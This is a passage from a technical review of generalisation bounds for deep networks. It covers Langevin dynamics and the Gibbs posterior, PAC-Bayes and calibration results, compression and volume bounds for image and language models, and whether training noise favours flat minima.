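Only the first term on the right depends on $Q$, and it is zero exactly when $Q = G_\beta$. The same number $\beta$ therefore sets both the noise in training and the weight of the KL divergence in the bound.

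### Waiting for the process to settle

If a run comes close to the Gibbs posterior, it inherits that distribution's generalisation gap. Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, took this route in three steps:

1. With a small enough step size, SGLD stays close to the continuous-time process.
2. The continuous-time process approaches the Gibbs posterior exponentially fast, at a rate that depends on a number $\lambda_*$, the *spectral gap*.
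3. Replacing one training example changes $J$ by only $1/n$ of the difference between two losses, so the Gibbs posterior barely moves. Its average generalisation gap is therefore small, of order $(\beta+d)^2/(\lambda_* n)$ for $d$ weights.

Like Farghly and Rebeschini, they assume a smooth and dissipative loss. They also show that the Gibbs posterior's average training loss is within roughly $(d\ln\beta)/\beta$ of the minimum. So $\beta$ must be well above $d$ to guarantee low training loss, and $\beta + d$ must be well below $\sqrt n$ to guarantee a small gap. With 50,000 examples, $\sqrt n$ is about 224, so the two guarantees are useful together only for a very small model.

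The spectral gap $\lambda_*$ makes matters worse, because it is small when the process moves slowly between valleys of the loss. Crossing from one valley to another takes a rare run of noise in the right direction, and the expected wait grows roughly like $e^{\beta h}$, where $h$ is the height of the ridge between them. For $\beta = 5{,}000$ and a ridge of only 0.01, that factor is $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. Raginsky and colleagues estimate that $1/\lambda_*$ can be exponential in $\beta + d$, and note that exponential dependence on $\beta$ is unavoidable with several local minima. They suggest letting $\beta$ grow only like $\ln n$, which is about 11 here. The excess test loss then shrinks like $1/\ln n$, and the required number of steps is still exponential in $d$.

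### A bound at every moment of training

Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* that the generalization bound holds even if the process never reaches the Gibbs posterior, as long as it never gets further from it than it was at the start.

Suppose training starts from weights drawn from $P$, and let $Q_t$ be their distribution at time $t$. Imagine a second run that follows the same rule on the same data but starts from $G_\beta$. Its distribution remains $G_\beta$ for ever, because $G_\beta$ is stationary. Applying the same random update to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart, so $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\Vert G_\beta)$ never rises. Harel and colleagues credit this observation to the information theorist Thomas Cover, and call it a generalised second law of thermodynamics. (If the stationary distribution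 is uniform, it is the familiar law that entropy never falls.)

The rest is algebra:

1. At the start, $\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert G_\beta) = \beta J(P) + \ln Z_\beta$, so $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\Vert G_\beta)$ is at most this at any later time.
2. By the identity above, $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\Vert P) = \mathrm{KL}(Q_t\Vert G_\beta) - \beta J(Q_t) - \ln Z_\beta$.
3. Substituting the first line into the second gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\Vert P) \le \beta\left[J(P) - J(Q_t)\right] \le \beta J(P).$$

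The constant $Z_\beta$, an integral over all possible weights that nobody can compute for a real network, cancels when we add the divergences in both directions. It enters $\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert G_\beta)$ with a plus sign and $\mathrm{KL}(G_\beta\Vert P)$ with a minus sign, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert G_\beta) + \mathrm{KL}(G_\beta\Vert P)$ is exactly $\beta[J(P) - J(G_\beta)]$.

The KL divergence is thus at most $\beta$ times the fall in training loss so far. Training time, the number of weights and the size of the gradients do not appear in this bound. In the last section's example, with $\beta = 5{,}000$, the comparison with a random walk gave a KL of 125,000 after 10,000 steps. An untrained two-class network has a logistic loss of about $\ln 2 = 0.69$, so the new limit is 3,466, however long training lasts.

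With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, the average generalisation gap over $Q_t$ is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\beta J(P) + \ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

The formula omits the small $\ln n$ term from McAllester's theorem, which is safe if one knows a bound on the initial loss before seeing the data. Otherwise, the term adds about 6 to a KL in the thousands. For $n = 50{,}000$, the formula bounds the gap by 0.19 at $\beta = n/10$ and 0.59 at $\beta = n$. If the training error is zero, Maurer's binary-KL form is tighter and bounds the test error by 0.07 at $\beta = n/10$ and 0.50 at $\beta = n$.

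Harel and colleagues show that a bound on the final distribution alone would not be enough by constructing a process whose start and end are both independent of the data, but which overfits in between. Their theorem excludes such cases by requiring $\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert G_\beta)$ to be finite as well as $\mathrm{KL}(G_\beta\Vert P)$.

### True labels and random labels

The limit $\beta J(P)$ is about the same for true labels and random ones, because an untrained network has about the same loss on both, so it cannot be used to predict which labels will lead to generalisation. It does rule out memorisation at high temperature. With $\beta = n/10$ and labels set by fair coin tosses, the binary-KL form implies that the average training error stays above 31% on all but 5% of training sets, no matter how large the network is or how long it trains.

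Memorisation becomes possible at about $\beta = n$, because fitting $n$ labels chosen by coin toss takes a KL of about $n\ln 2$, and the KL is at most $\beta\ln 2$. So if a network reaches a low training error at a $\beta$ well below $n$, the labels must have some structure that it could learn. The theorem doesn't explain why a network can learn the structure in real labels at that temperature.

### The conditions

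The theorem covers Langevin dynamics under these conditions:

- Training runs in continuous time, and the training loss is non-negative and twice continuously differentiable.
- The noise is equally strong in every direction.
- Either the weights start from a Gaussian and weight decay pulls them back toward that same Gaussian, or they start uniformly spread over a box and bounce off its walls.

The bound can use a different measure of error from the training loss, so one can train on logistic loss and count mistakes in the bound. Another version applies to the single network returned by one run, but it replaces the average initial loss with the largest possible initial loss, which is infinite when the loss is unbounded and the initialization is Gaussian.

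The bound depends heavily on how well the starting distribution matches the regulariser. If the starting Gaussian is 10% narrower than the one that weight decay maintains, each weight adds about 0.01 to the KL. A million weights add about 10,400, which raises the gap bound at $\beta = n/10$ from 0.19 to 0.37. Harel and colleagues note that one can instead loosen the regulariser for a single layer, so that only that layer's weights add to the KL.

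Harel and colleagues describe the required weight decay as small in realistic cases, with little visible effect over practical training times. Its size depends on the layer. For weights with an initial variance of 1/1,000, typical with 1,000 inputs per unit, the coefficient at $\beta = 5{,}000$ is 0.2, or 400 times the common value of 0.0005. Still, the constraint on the weights cannot explain the bound by itself, because they prove that ReLU networks with weights confined to a box of the usual initial size can fit any labels on $m$ points, using only a constant multiple of $m$ parameters.

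A bound that holds for all training times needs some regularisation, because a large enough unregularised network would probably fit random labels eventually, and its generalisation gap would then be large.

Ordinary SGD is further from these conditions. Its noise may be confined to a few directions, which can make the KL infinite. Large steps also change the stationary distribution, usually to one with no known formula. One remedy is a Metropolis–Hastings test, which rejects some steps at random so that the stationary distribution is exactly $G_\beta$. The argument then works in discrete time too.

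### Experiments with small networks

Harel and colleagues trained networks with SGLD on two-class versions of standard image tasks. For MNIST, they used a fully connected network with four hidden layers and about 365,000 weights, and trained it for 60 passes through the data. The gap bounds in this table hold with 99% confidence, and the last column adds the training error to the gap bound.

| $\beta/n$ | Training error | Test error | Bound on the gap | Bound on the test error |
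|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.107 | 0.116 | 0.105 | 0.212 |
| 0.15 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.234 | 0.283 |
| 0.4 | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.381 | 0.409 |
| 0.7 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.504 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.603 | 0.619 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.853 | 0.862 |
| No noise | 0.000 | 0.023 | above 1 | above 1 |

The first three bounds are below the 0.5 of random guessing. With the same numbers, the binary-KL form lowers these bounds to about 0.18, 0.22 and 0.33, and the fourth to 0.45. Dziugaite and Roy's certificate of 0.161 on a similar task is tighter, but it took a long search after training, whereas anyone can compute the gap bounds here before training.

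More noise shrinks the gap between training and test error, as the theorem predicts, but it also raises the training error. The noisiest run had the best bound but the worst test error, and on MNIST the network trained without noise was the most accurate. Harel and colleagues state that their result does not imply that noise improves test error. The benefit they see is that noise keeps the training error high when a task cannot be learned, so nobody mistakes memorisation for learning.

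A moderate amount of noise often raises the test error little, if at all. On FashionMNIST, the test error was 6.7% at $\beta = 2n$ and 6.8% without noise. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, as $\beta$ rose from $0.4n$ to $2n$, the training error fell from 1.8% to 0.9% while the test error stayed between 3.4% and 3.7%. Noise clearly helped in one synthetic task, where the label was the parity of three bits hidden among 70. The network overfitted when $\beta$ was $n^2$ or more and did better with $\beta$ between $1.5n$ and $12n$.

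The theorem does not cover any of these runs, because they used discrete steps and the loss of a ReLU network is not twice differentiable. The measured gaps were all far below the bounds, so there is no evidence here that violating the theorem's assumptions matters, but bounds this loose are a weak test.

### How much noise training can tolerate

A useful bound requires a $\beta$ of order $n$ or less, and whether a network can still learn at that temperature depends on the shape of its loss. Harel and colleagues analyze linear regression with $d$ Gaussian inputs and noisy labels. Once the process has settled, the noise adds about $d/(2\beta)$ to the training loss, which is 0.01 for 100 inputs and $\beta = 5{,}000$. When $\beta$ is well above $d$ and well below $n$, the bound is informative and the noise raises the training and test losses only slightly.

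The same calculation applies near any minimum where the loss is roughly quadratic. Each direction in which the loss curves much more sharply than the weight-decay penalty adds $1/2\beta$ to the loss. If $\beta = 5{,}000$ and we can accept a rise of 0.05, the network can have up to 500 such directions, even if it has a million weights. Training will therefore reach a low loss at this temperature only where the loss curves sharply in relatively few directions, even though curvature does not appear in the bound.

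*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) applies a stronger version of the second-law argument to Langevin dynamics with matched weight decay. It proves that the expected training loss of networks with smooth, bounded activations and squared loss falls exponentially fast to a floor. The rate does not depend on the temperature, and the proof, unlike many earlier ones, does not require the weights to stay near their starting values.

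Their theorem requires $\beta$ to be at least of order $n/\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ measures how distinct the training inputs are and never exceeds a constant. The floor also contains a term proportional to $n/(\lambda_1\beta)$, so the theorem guarantees a small loss only when $\beta$ is well above $n$, where the bound of Harel and colleagues is no longer useful. The layers must also be very wide. For $\beta = n = 50{,}000$, the width condition requires billions of units, ignoring constants.

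Better proofs under the same assumptions could not close the gap between the two results. Tsipory and colleagues assume only that the labels are bounded, so their theorem also covers random labels, which no network can fit at a $\beta$ far below $n$. A proof that training succeeds at the temperatures where the generalisation bound is informative would have to assume some structure in the labels.

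Varying the noise during training can also lower the KL bound. Harel and colleagues analyze noise with variance proportional to $J(w) + \alpha$, for a small constant $\alpha$, with weights confined to a box. This noise fades as the loss falls, and the KL is at most $(\beta+1)\ln(1 + J(P)/\alpha)$. With $\beta = 5{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the noise near zero loss is as weak as uniform noise with an inverse temperature of 500,000, ten times $n$. The KL bound is about 21,300, compared with about 347,000 for uniform noise that weak, and the binary-KL form gives a test error of at most 0.35 at zero training error. Their experiments used only uniform noise, so nobody has yet checked whether networks train well this way.

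### The area under the training curve

The limit $\beta J(P)$ is wasteful when the loss falls quickly. Maurer and colleagues replace it with a quantity that depends on the labels. It relies on a standard identity from statistical mechanics: the derivative of $-\ln Z_\beta$ with respect to $\beta$ is $J(G_\beta)$, the average training loss of the Gibbs posterior. Integrating from zero gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(G_\beta\Vert P) = \int_0^\beta \left[J(G_\gamma) - J(G_\beta)\right]d\gamma.$$

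If we plot the Gibbs posterior's average training loss against the inverse temperature, the KL is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the curve's final height. The curve never rises, because its slope is minus the variance of the loss. Harel and colleagues' upper bound on the KL is the area of the whole rectangle of width $\beta$ and height $J(P)$.

Suppose $n = 50{,}000$ and the loss lies between 0 and 1. The loss starts at 0.5 and is at most 0.1 from $\beta = 1{,}000$ and at most 0.01 from $\beta = 10{,}000$. At $\beta = 200{,}000$, four times $n$, the area under the loss curve is at most $500 + 900 + 1{,}900 = 3{,}300$. If the network makes no training errors, the binary-KL form then bounds its test error by 6.4%. The rectangle of height 0.5 and width 200,000 has an area of 100,000, which gives a vacuous bound of 86%.

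With random labels, the final training error can be just as low, but the area must be at least about 34,650 if the network fits them all, which means the loss would have to stay near 0.5 until $\beta$ was about 70,000. So the network generalises from the labels it can already fit when the noise is strong, and the training errors for the two kinds of labels differ at high temperature even if both end at zero. Earlier bounds for the Gibbs posterior, of order $\beta/n$ or $\sqrt{\beta/n}$, are the same for both kinds of labels and are vacuous once $\beta$ exceeds $n$.

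With Langevin dynamics, the benefit appears only gradually. For a run that starts from the prior, Maurer and colleagues bound the KL by a weighted average of the rectangle and the full area under the curve. The weight on the rectangle is $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\Vert G_\beta)/\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert G_\beta)$, which starts at 1 and falls as the process approaches the Gibbs posterior. This bound is tighter than that of Harel and colleagues at every time after the start. But it is much tighter only when the process is close to the Gibbs posterior, and the known guarantees that it gets close become very weak as $\beta$ grows, as in the work of Raginsky and colleagues.

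### Calibration with random labels

To compute the area one needs the Gibbs posterior's average loss at many temperatures, and SGLD only approximates it. Maurer and colleagues can bound the error of the approximation, but the bound is far too coarse. Their smallest network has 392,500 weights. Even with optimistic constants, distinguishing one temperature from double that temperature would take a step size of the order of $10^{-7}$, while their runs used 0.005 or 0.01. They therefore replace the error terms with a calibration:

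1. Train the network with SGLD at a series of inverse temperatures, such as 0, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 64,000. At each one, wait until a running average of the loss stops falling, and record the loss.
2. Add up the area $A$ under these points. Do the same with randomly labelled copies of the data to get a second area, $\bar A$.
3. The true error on random two-class labels is 1/2. Find the smallest factor $r$ for which the PAC-Bayes bound, with $r\bar A$ in place of the KL, gives at least 1/2 at every temperature.
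4. Use $rA$ as the KL for the true labels.

The last step assumes that the true KL divergences for real and random labels have the same ratio as the two measured areas. Maurer and colleagues argue that the inputs and the network are the same in both cases, so SGLD should distort both areas similarly. They sketch a proof for Bayesian linear regression at very low temperature, but have none for neural networks.

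The third step also needs the assumption that the PAC-Bayes bound is tight on random labels. The factor $r$ makes $r\bar A$ just large enough to be consistent with an error of 1/2, but the actual KL could be much larger, as it was when Dziugaite and Roy optimised a posterior on random labels. The calibrated numbers are therefore estimates of a bound, without the guarantee of a risk certificate.

They have been good estimates so far. The table shows results for $n = 8{,}000$ training examples at $\beta = 8n = 64{,}000$. The MNIST task is the two-class task that Dziugaite and Roy used, and the CIFAR10 task separates animals from vehicles. LeNet-5 and VGG-16 are standard convolutional networks, and the other networks are fully connected.

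| Task and network | Factor $r$ | Calibrated bound | Test error, SGLD | Test error, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.77 | 0.086 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | 0.26 | 0.131 | 0.055 | 0.036 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.08 | 0.038 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR10, two hidden layers | 0.89 | 0.227 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| CIFAR10, three hidden layers | 0.24 | 0.281 | 0.178 | 0.142 |
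| CIFAR10, VGG-16 | 0.18 | 0.203 | 0.090 | 0.093 |

All six bounds are above the SGLD test errors, some only slightly. For each task, the bounds for the three networks at $\beta = 1{,}000$ are already in the same order as the networks' eventual test errors, which supports the idea that success at high temperature predicts generalisation at low temperature.

Every calibration factor is below 1, so calibration always shrinks the measured area, by 92% for LeNet-5. For the two-layer MNIST network, the factor was stable over ten random seeds, at $0.75 \pm 0.02$. Across architectures it varies more than tenfold, and no theory predicts its value. Much of the tightness of the closest bounds in the table therefore comes from calibration, the least justified step.

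On the full ten-class MNIST task, Maurer and colleagues report a bound of 0.247 for a fully connected network with a test error of 0.034, and 0.2025 for a convolutional network with a test error of 0.018. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, who also chose the prior without the data, reported certificates of 0.316 and 0.217 for the corresponding networks, whose test errors were nearly three times as high. However, only the older certificates are proven, because the newer figures leave out the error of the SGLD approximation.

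Maurer and colleagues suggest that bounds at very low temperature may carry over to plain SGD, which they regard as the zero-temperature limit of SGLD. In the table, the SGD test errors are all below the calibrated bounds. They are also lower than the SGLD test errors for five of the six networks, so the added noise usually made the network less accurate in these experiments too.

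## The case for simple functions: compression and volume bounds

The bounds so far depend on how much noise a trained network's weights tolerate, or how much noise training added to them. A third group of researchers thinks the focus should instead be on the function the network computes, because its predictions depend only on that function, and a vast number of different weight settings compute the same one. On this view, a network generalises because its function is simple, regardless of the shape of the loss around the weights that training found.

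Simplicity here can mean a short description or a high probability under random weights. The two are closely related because a function with a $k$-bit description can have a prior probability of $2^{-k}$, and a function with probability $2^{-k}$ needs only about $k$ bits under a suitable code.

### A price per bit

Suppose we fix a code for networks before seeing the data, and no codeword is the beginning of another. The sum of $2^{-k}$ over all codewords, where $k$ is the codeword's length in bits, is then at most 1, so these values can serve as the prior probabilities in the Occam's razor bound. A single network with a $k$-bit code has a KL divergence of at most $k\ln 2$, and its weights need no added noise. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) extends this to other codes by adding a term for the length of the message. Allowing any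 length up to $2^{72}$ bits adds only 50 nats.

At zero training error, the binary-KL form limits the test error to about $1-2^{-k/n}$. With two balanced classes, this bound is better than guessing only if $k < n$. With ten, $k$ must be less than about $3.3n$. In both cases, the network must take fewer bits than a list of the training labels. For MNIST's 60,000 training labels, that list takes 25 KB. A version of the convolutional network LeNet-5 with 431,000 32-bit weights takes 1.7 MB, about 70 times the size of the list.

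### Noise inside the network

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) found a reason why trained networks compress well. When they added noise to a layer's output instead of its weights, the later layers damped it relative to the signal. For example, suppose a layer stretches 10 of its 1,000 input directions by a factor of 10 and leaves the others unchanged. A signal in those 10 directions grows tenfold. Random noise spreads over all 1,000 directions and grows by a factor of only about 1.4, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises about sevenfold.

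This damping allows a crude approximation of each layer:

1. Before seeing the data, generate a list of random matrices from a fixed seed.
2. Replace the layer's weight matrix with a weighted sum of these matrices, and store only the coefficients.
3. The replacement disturbs the layer's output in a way that resembles random noise. Later layers damp it, so a fairly short list is enough.

The review *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) gives the condition that each output of the compressed network must stay within some $\gamma$ of the original network's output. The compressed network then correctly classifies any training example that the original classifies correctly by a margin of more than $2\gamma$.

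In this account, robustness to noise matters because it makes the network simple. The resulting bound is vacuous even on MNIST, according to Zhou and colleagues. It also covers only the compressed network, though *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later extended it to the original network.

### Compressed image classifiers

Zhou and colleagues applied existing compression methods to LeNet-5. They removed 98.5% of its weights, rounded the rest to a few shared values, and stored the result in 8.1 KiB. Because the remaining weights also tolerated some Gaussian noise, they could use the "bits back" argument to reduce the effective size to 6.23 KiB, which gave a bound of 46% on the test error.

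The ImageNet experiment used MobileNet, a small network designed for phones. The network's effective size was 350 KiB, and it classified 65% of the training images correctly. That size is 1.99 million nats, or 1.55 for each of the 1.28 million training images, and the binary-KL form gives an error bound of 96.5%. This was the first nonvacuous bound for ImageNet, but it was only slightly below the 99.9% error of random guessing among 1,000 classes.

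Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained much shorter codes in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They restricted training to a random subspace:

$$w = w_0 + Av,$$

where $w_0$ is the random starting point, $A$ is a fixed random matrix, and $v$ has far fewer entries than $w$. Anyone with the random seed can rebuild $w_0$ and $A$, so the code needs to contain only $v$. They rounded $v$ to a small set of learned values and gave common values shorter codewords. They then chose the subspace dimension that minimised the bound, at a cost of a few extra bits.

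The best MNIST code took 0.38 KB. In the table below, the earlier bounds for the middle three datasets come from the paper's own runs of the method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. The bounds in the last column use a prior centred on a network trained on a different dataset.

| Dataset | Earlier bound | Compression bound | With transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 21.7% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 46.5% | 32.8% | 28.2% |
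| CIFAR10 | 89.9% | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR100 | 100% | 94.6% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | – |

Lotfi and colleagues also used the bounds to test the link between simplicity and structure in the data. They compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with 500,000 weights. On CIFAR10, the convolutional network compressed better and had the better bound. When they shuffled the pixels, which destroys the local patterns that convolutions exploit, the fully connected network had the better bound. With shuffled labels, neither network had a useful bound at any subspace dimension.

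Networks can evidently reach functions as simple with full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise, as with SGD, at least when training stays within a random subspace. On MNIST, the best bound was 11.55% with SGD and 11.20% with full-batch gradient descent. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, the bounds were 74.7% with SGD and 75.3% with full-batch gradient descent.

Conversely, Zhou and colleagues proved that if a training method overfits on average, the networks it produces must have high entropy, so no code can compress them well on average. When they pruned networks trained on CIFAR10 with varying shares of random labels, removing half the weights did almost no harm to any of them. With further pruning, the networks trained on more random labels lost training accuracy faster.

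### Language models

Text poses two new problems, because the words in a document are not independent examples and the usual training loss has no upper limit. That loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the next token, which is a word or part of one. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi's group, 2023) treats each document as one example and caps the loss by mixing a little uniform guessing into the predictions. It obtained the first nonvacuous bounds for language models. But a modern model has hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so the method needs to compress the model by a factor of more than 100. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues say in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) that this much compression severely harms the model's performance.

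*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens instead of documents, which gives far more data points but a narrower guarantee. It covers the average loss when each next token is drawn afresh after the same training context, so it does not directly cover new documents. Finzi and colleagues tightened this approach with an inequality that takes the variation of the loss into account. For a model with $N$ parameters of $b$ bits each, trained on $D$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$, they bound this loss by roughly

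$$J + C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + q, \qquad C = \frac{bN\ln 2}{D}.$$

Here $J$ is the original model's training loss, $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies between tokens, and $q$ is the rise in training loss from rounding the parameters to $b$ bits. The term $\sqrt{2C}$ is a penalty for capping the loss.

Compute-optimal training, which gets the lowest loss from a given amount of computation, uses about 20 tokens per parameter. If each parameter takes three bits and there are 50,000 possible tokens, the bound adds about 1.8 nats to the training loss. A training loss of 2 nats then gives a bound of 3.8 nats, which corresponds to choosing among 45 equally likely tokens. Random guessing has a loss of about 11 nats.

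Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia family of open models at four bits per parameter. They left out the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, because the rounding failed. The bound improved with model size, but its two largest added terms did not shrink, since $C$ is constant when the number of bits per parameter and the ratio of parameters to tokens are fixed.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, shortened the code by describing the training process instead of the final parameters. Their method trains a "student" model alongside a "teacher" that learns from real text:

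1. The student generates many candidate batches of text from a shared random seed.
2. The encoder uses the teacher's probabilities to pick one candidate, in such a way that the result is distributed like text from the teacher.
3. The code records only the number of that candidate. This takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over text.
4. The student trains on the chosen batch, and the process repeats.

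A receiver can rebuild the student from these numbers alone. If the student's predictions already match the teacher's, a step adds almost nothing to the length of the code, however many parameters the models have. Producing the code would take exponentially long, but the bound depends only on the code's length, which takes 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training to calculate.

For compute-optimal models, the code takes about one bit per parameter. In the formula above, going from four bits to one reduces $C\ln V$ from 1.50 to 0.37 nats and $\sqrt{2C}$ from 0.53 to 0.26. For models of up to a billion parameters, the bounds are tighter than those for an idealised four-bit rounding that doesn't increase the loss. Larger models also needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, so these bounds don't favour small networks as the earlier image bounds did, even though large networks tend to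 generalise better.

The code describes the student, so the guarantee does not cover the teacher. Like the sums over noisy training steps, the code's length never falls, even if the student later forgets what it learned. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass. These results show that the models are compressible, but they don't explain why learning from natural text takes so few bits.

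### The volume of weights that fit

Valle-Pérez and Louis avoid having to find a code. Their paper *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) starts from the probability $p$ that random weights, drawn from the prior, classify the whole training set correctly. Let $Q$ be the prior restricted to those weights. Its training error is zero and its KL divergence is exactly $\ln(1/p)$, so Maurer's inequality gives

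$$L(Q) \le 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\ln\frac1p + \ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}\right).$$

There are $2^{10{,}000}$ ways to label 10,000 training examples with two classes, so the average probability of a labelling is about $10^{-3010}$. If a labelling is no more probable than this, the bound is 50%. If the true labels have a probability of $10^{-434}$, the bound is 9.6%. Random weights would never fit either set of labels in practice, but the bound depends on how improbable the fit is.

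For a given prior, no posterior with zero training error has a smaller KL divergence than this $Q$. A Gaussian around one minimum covers only part of the volume, so its KL divergence is larger. The volume also includes every solution obtained by reordering the hidden units, which Dziugaite and Roy could not account for when they centred a Gaussian on one solution.

A probability like $10^{-434}$ is too small to measure by sampling, so Valle-Pérez and Louis estimate it with a *Gaussian process*. As the layers of a random network become wider, its outputs on any fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution whose covariance depends on the architecture. In this limit, $p$ is the probability that a Gaussian vector has the right sign in every coordinate, which one can approximate numerically.

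The probability $p$ is the probability of fitting the first example, times the probability of fitting the second given that the first fits, and so on. If $\epsilon_i$ is the chance of getting example $i$ wrong after fitting the earlier ones, $\ln(1/p)$ is roughly the sum of the $\epsilon_i$ once they are small. The bound is therefore close to the average error over the whole learning curve, while the true error is the error at its end. If the error falls like $n^{-a}$, with $a$ below 1, the average exceeds the final value by a factor of $1/(1-a)$, or 1.4 for $a = 0.3$. This fits a theorem of Valle-Pérez and Louis that, for learning curves of this kind, the bound is optimal up to a constant factor on large training sets.

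In Bayesian statistics, $p$ is the *marginal likelihood*, a standard score for comparing models. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) accepts that it can yield valid PAC-Bayes bounds, but argues that the best bounds in deep learning have only limited connections to the marginal likelihood or to generalisation.

Valle-Pérez and Louis tested their bound in over 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets. The bound was nonvacuous and tracked how error changed with architecture, dataset and amount of training data, including the difference in error between two ways of pooling neighbouring pixels. It did not capture the effects of network width or the choice of optimiser.

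A later paper confirmed the pattern for a ResNet-50. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, computed the bound on two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10. It put the three datasets in the right order of difficulty and reproduced their learning curves, which fall fastest for MNIST and slowest for CIFAR10. It also rose steadily as they corrupted more of the labels in 10,000 FashionMNIST examples. (A weight-based PAC-Bayes measure gave nearly the same values for all three datasets. Their tests of such measures come later.)

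### Errors in the compressed network

Zhang and Louis are much less impressed by compression bounds for image classifiers. They split the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues into the compressed network's training error and a KL term. The training error was large and grew with the training set until it was close to the test error. The KL term barely changed with the number of examples and was much the same for MNIST and CIFAR10. They conclude that the bounds mostly measure the error added by compression, whereas the original networks have almost no training error.

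The published ImageNet figures support this objection. The compressed network took 46.3 KB to encode, or about 0.2 nats per training image. At that code length, the binary-KL form implies that a network with an error bound of 93.5% misclassified nearly three-quarters of its training images. Such a network does little to explain why an accurate ImageNet classifier generalises. The objection is weaker for MNIST, where the same calculation gives a training error of only about 4%.

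The flat KL term is also less damaging than it seems. Zhang and Louis report it for particular subspace dimensions. The code's length is roughly the dimension times the number of bits per coordinate, so it can hardly grow when the dimension is fixed, and a model of fixed size will fit a larger training set less closely. Lotfi and colleagues choose the dimension separately for each problem, which lets the code grow when a harder dataset justifies it. A fairer test would choose the dimension again at every sample size.

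A compression bound at least measures a property of the network, whereas a validation set gives the same guarantee to any two models with equal held-out error. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* points out that the validation guarantee is the same even if one fine-tuned adaptor takes a thousand bits to describe and the other a million.

### Training and the volume bound

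The volume bound has the opposite weakness, since it depends on the architecture and the data but is the same for every optimiser, learning rate and batch size. It applies to functions that fit the data, drawn in proportion to their prior probability, so it covers SGD only if SGD finds functions in roughly the same proportions. The Gaussian process also leaves out *feature learning*, in which hidden units change to respond to useful patterns. Zhang and Louis accept that feature learning can be crucial to how fast the error falls on some datasets.

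They reply that they use the bound "as a calibration tool, not an oracle". Gaussian processes predict about as well as trained networks on the datasets they tested, so the architecture's bias towards certain functions may explain most of the generalisation there. If the bound stopped tracking the error on another task, that would be evidence that training itself matters. This defence is reasonable for small image datasets but leaves open whether the account extends to the networks for which feature learning matters most.

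One way to account for training is to add up prediction errors along a real learning curve. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, split the training data into 40 blocks. They trained a network on the first few blocks, recorded its loss on the next block, added that block to the training set, and continued. The sum of these losses, minus the final network's training loss, is the *prequential regret*. It depends on the optimiser as well as the architecture. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR10, its correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.92. An estimate of the mutual information between the weights and the training set had a correlation of only 0.08 with the gap in error rates.

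The high correlation is partly by construction, because each new block acts as a small test set before it joins the training data. The regret is a good indicator of generalisation, but the accompanying theorem does not yet give a useful guarantee based on it. The bound includes a term for describing which examples were in the training set, and for deterministic training this term alone makes the bound so loose that it would hold even if every test example were misclassified.

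## Does noise lead training to flat minima?

Bounds based on training noise hold wherever a run ends, while those based on flatness apply to a minimum regardless of how training reached it. Together they form one explanation only if noise steers training towards flat regions. Langevin noise favours flat regions, given enough time. Whether the noise in ordinary SGD does so depends on how it relates to the curvature. A large step size can also exclude sharp minima, even without noise.

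### The volume of a basin

Langevin dynamics settles at the Gibbs posterior, whose density at any point depends only on the prior and the training loss there. A wide basin still gets more of the total probability, because it contains more points with a low loss. To estimate how much more, replace the loss around a minimum $w_k$ with its quadratic approximation and integrate. This *Laplace approximation* gives the basin a weight proportional to

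$$\frac{P(w_k)\,e^{-\beta J(w_k)}}{\sqrt{\det H_k}},$$

where the determinant of the Hessian $H_k$ is the product of its eigenvalues. Suppose two basins have equal loss and equal prior density, but one has twice the curvature in 100 directions. Its determinant is $2^{100}$ times larger, so its weight is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, times smaller.

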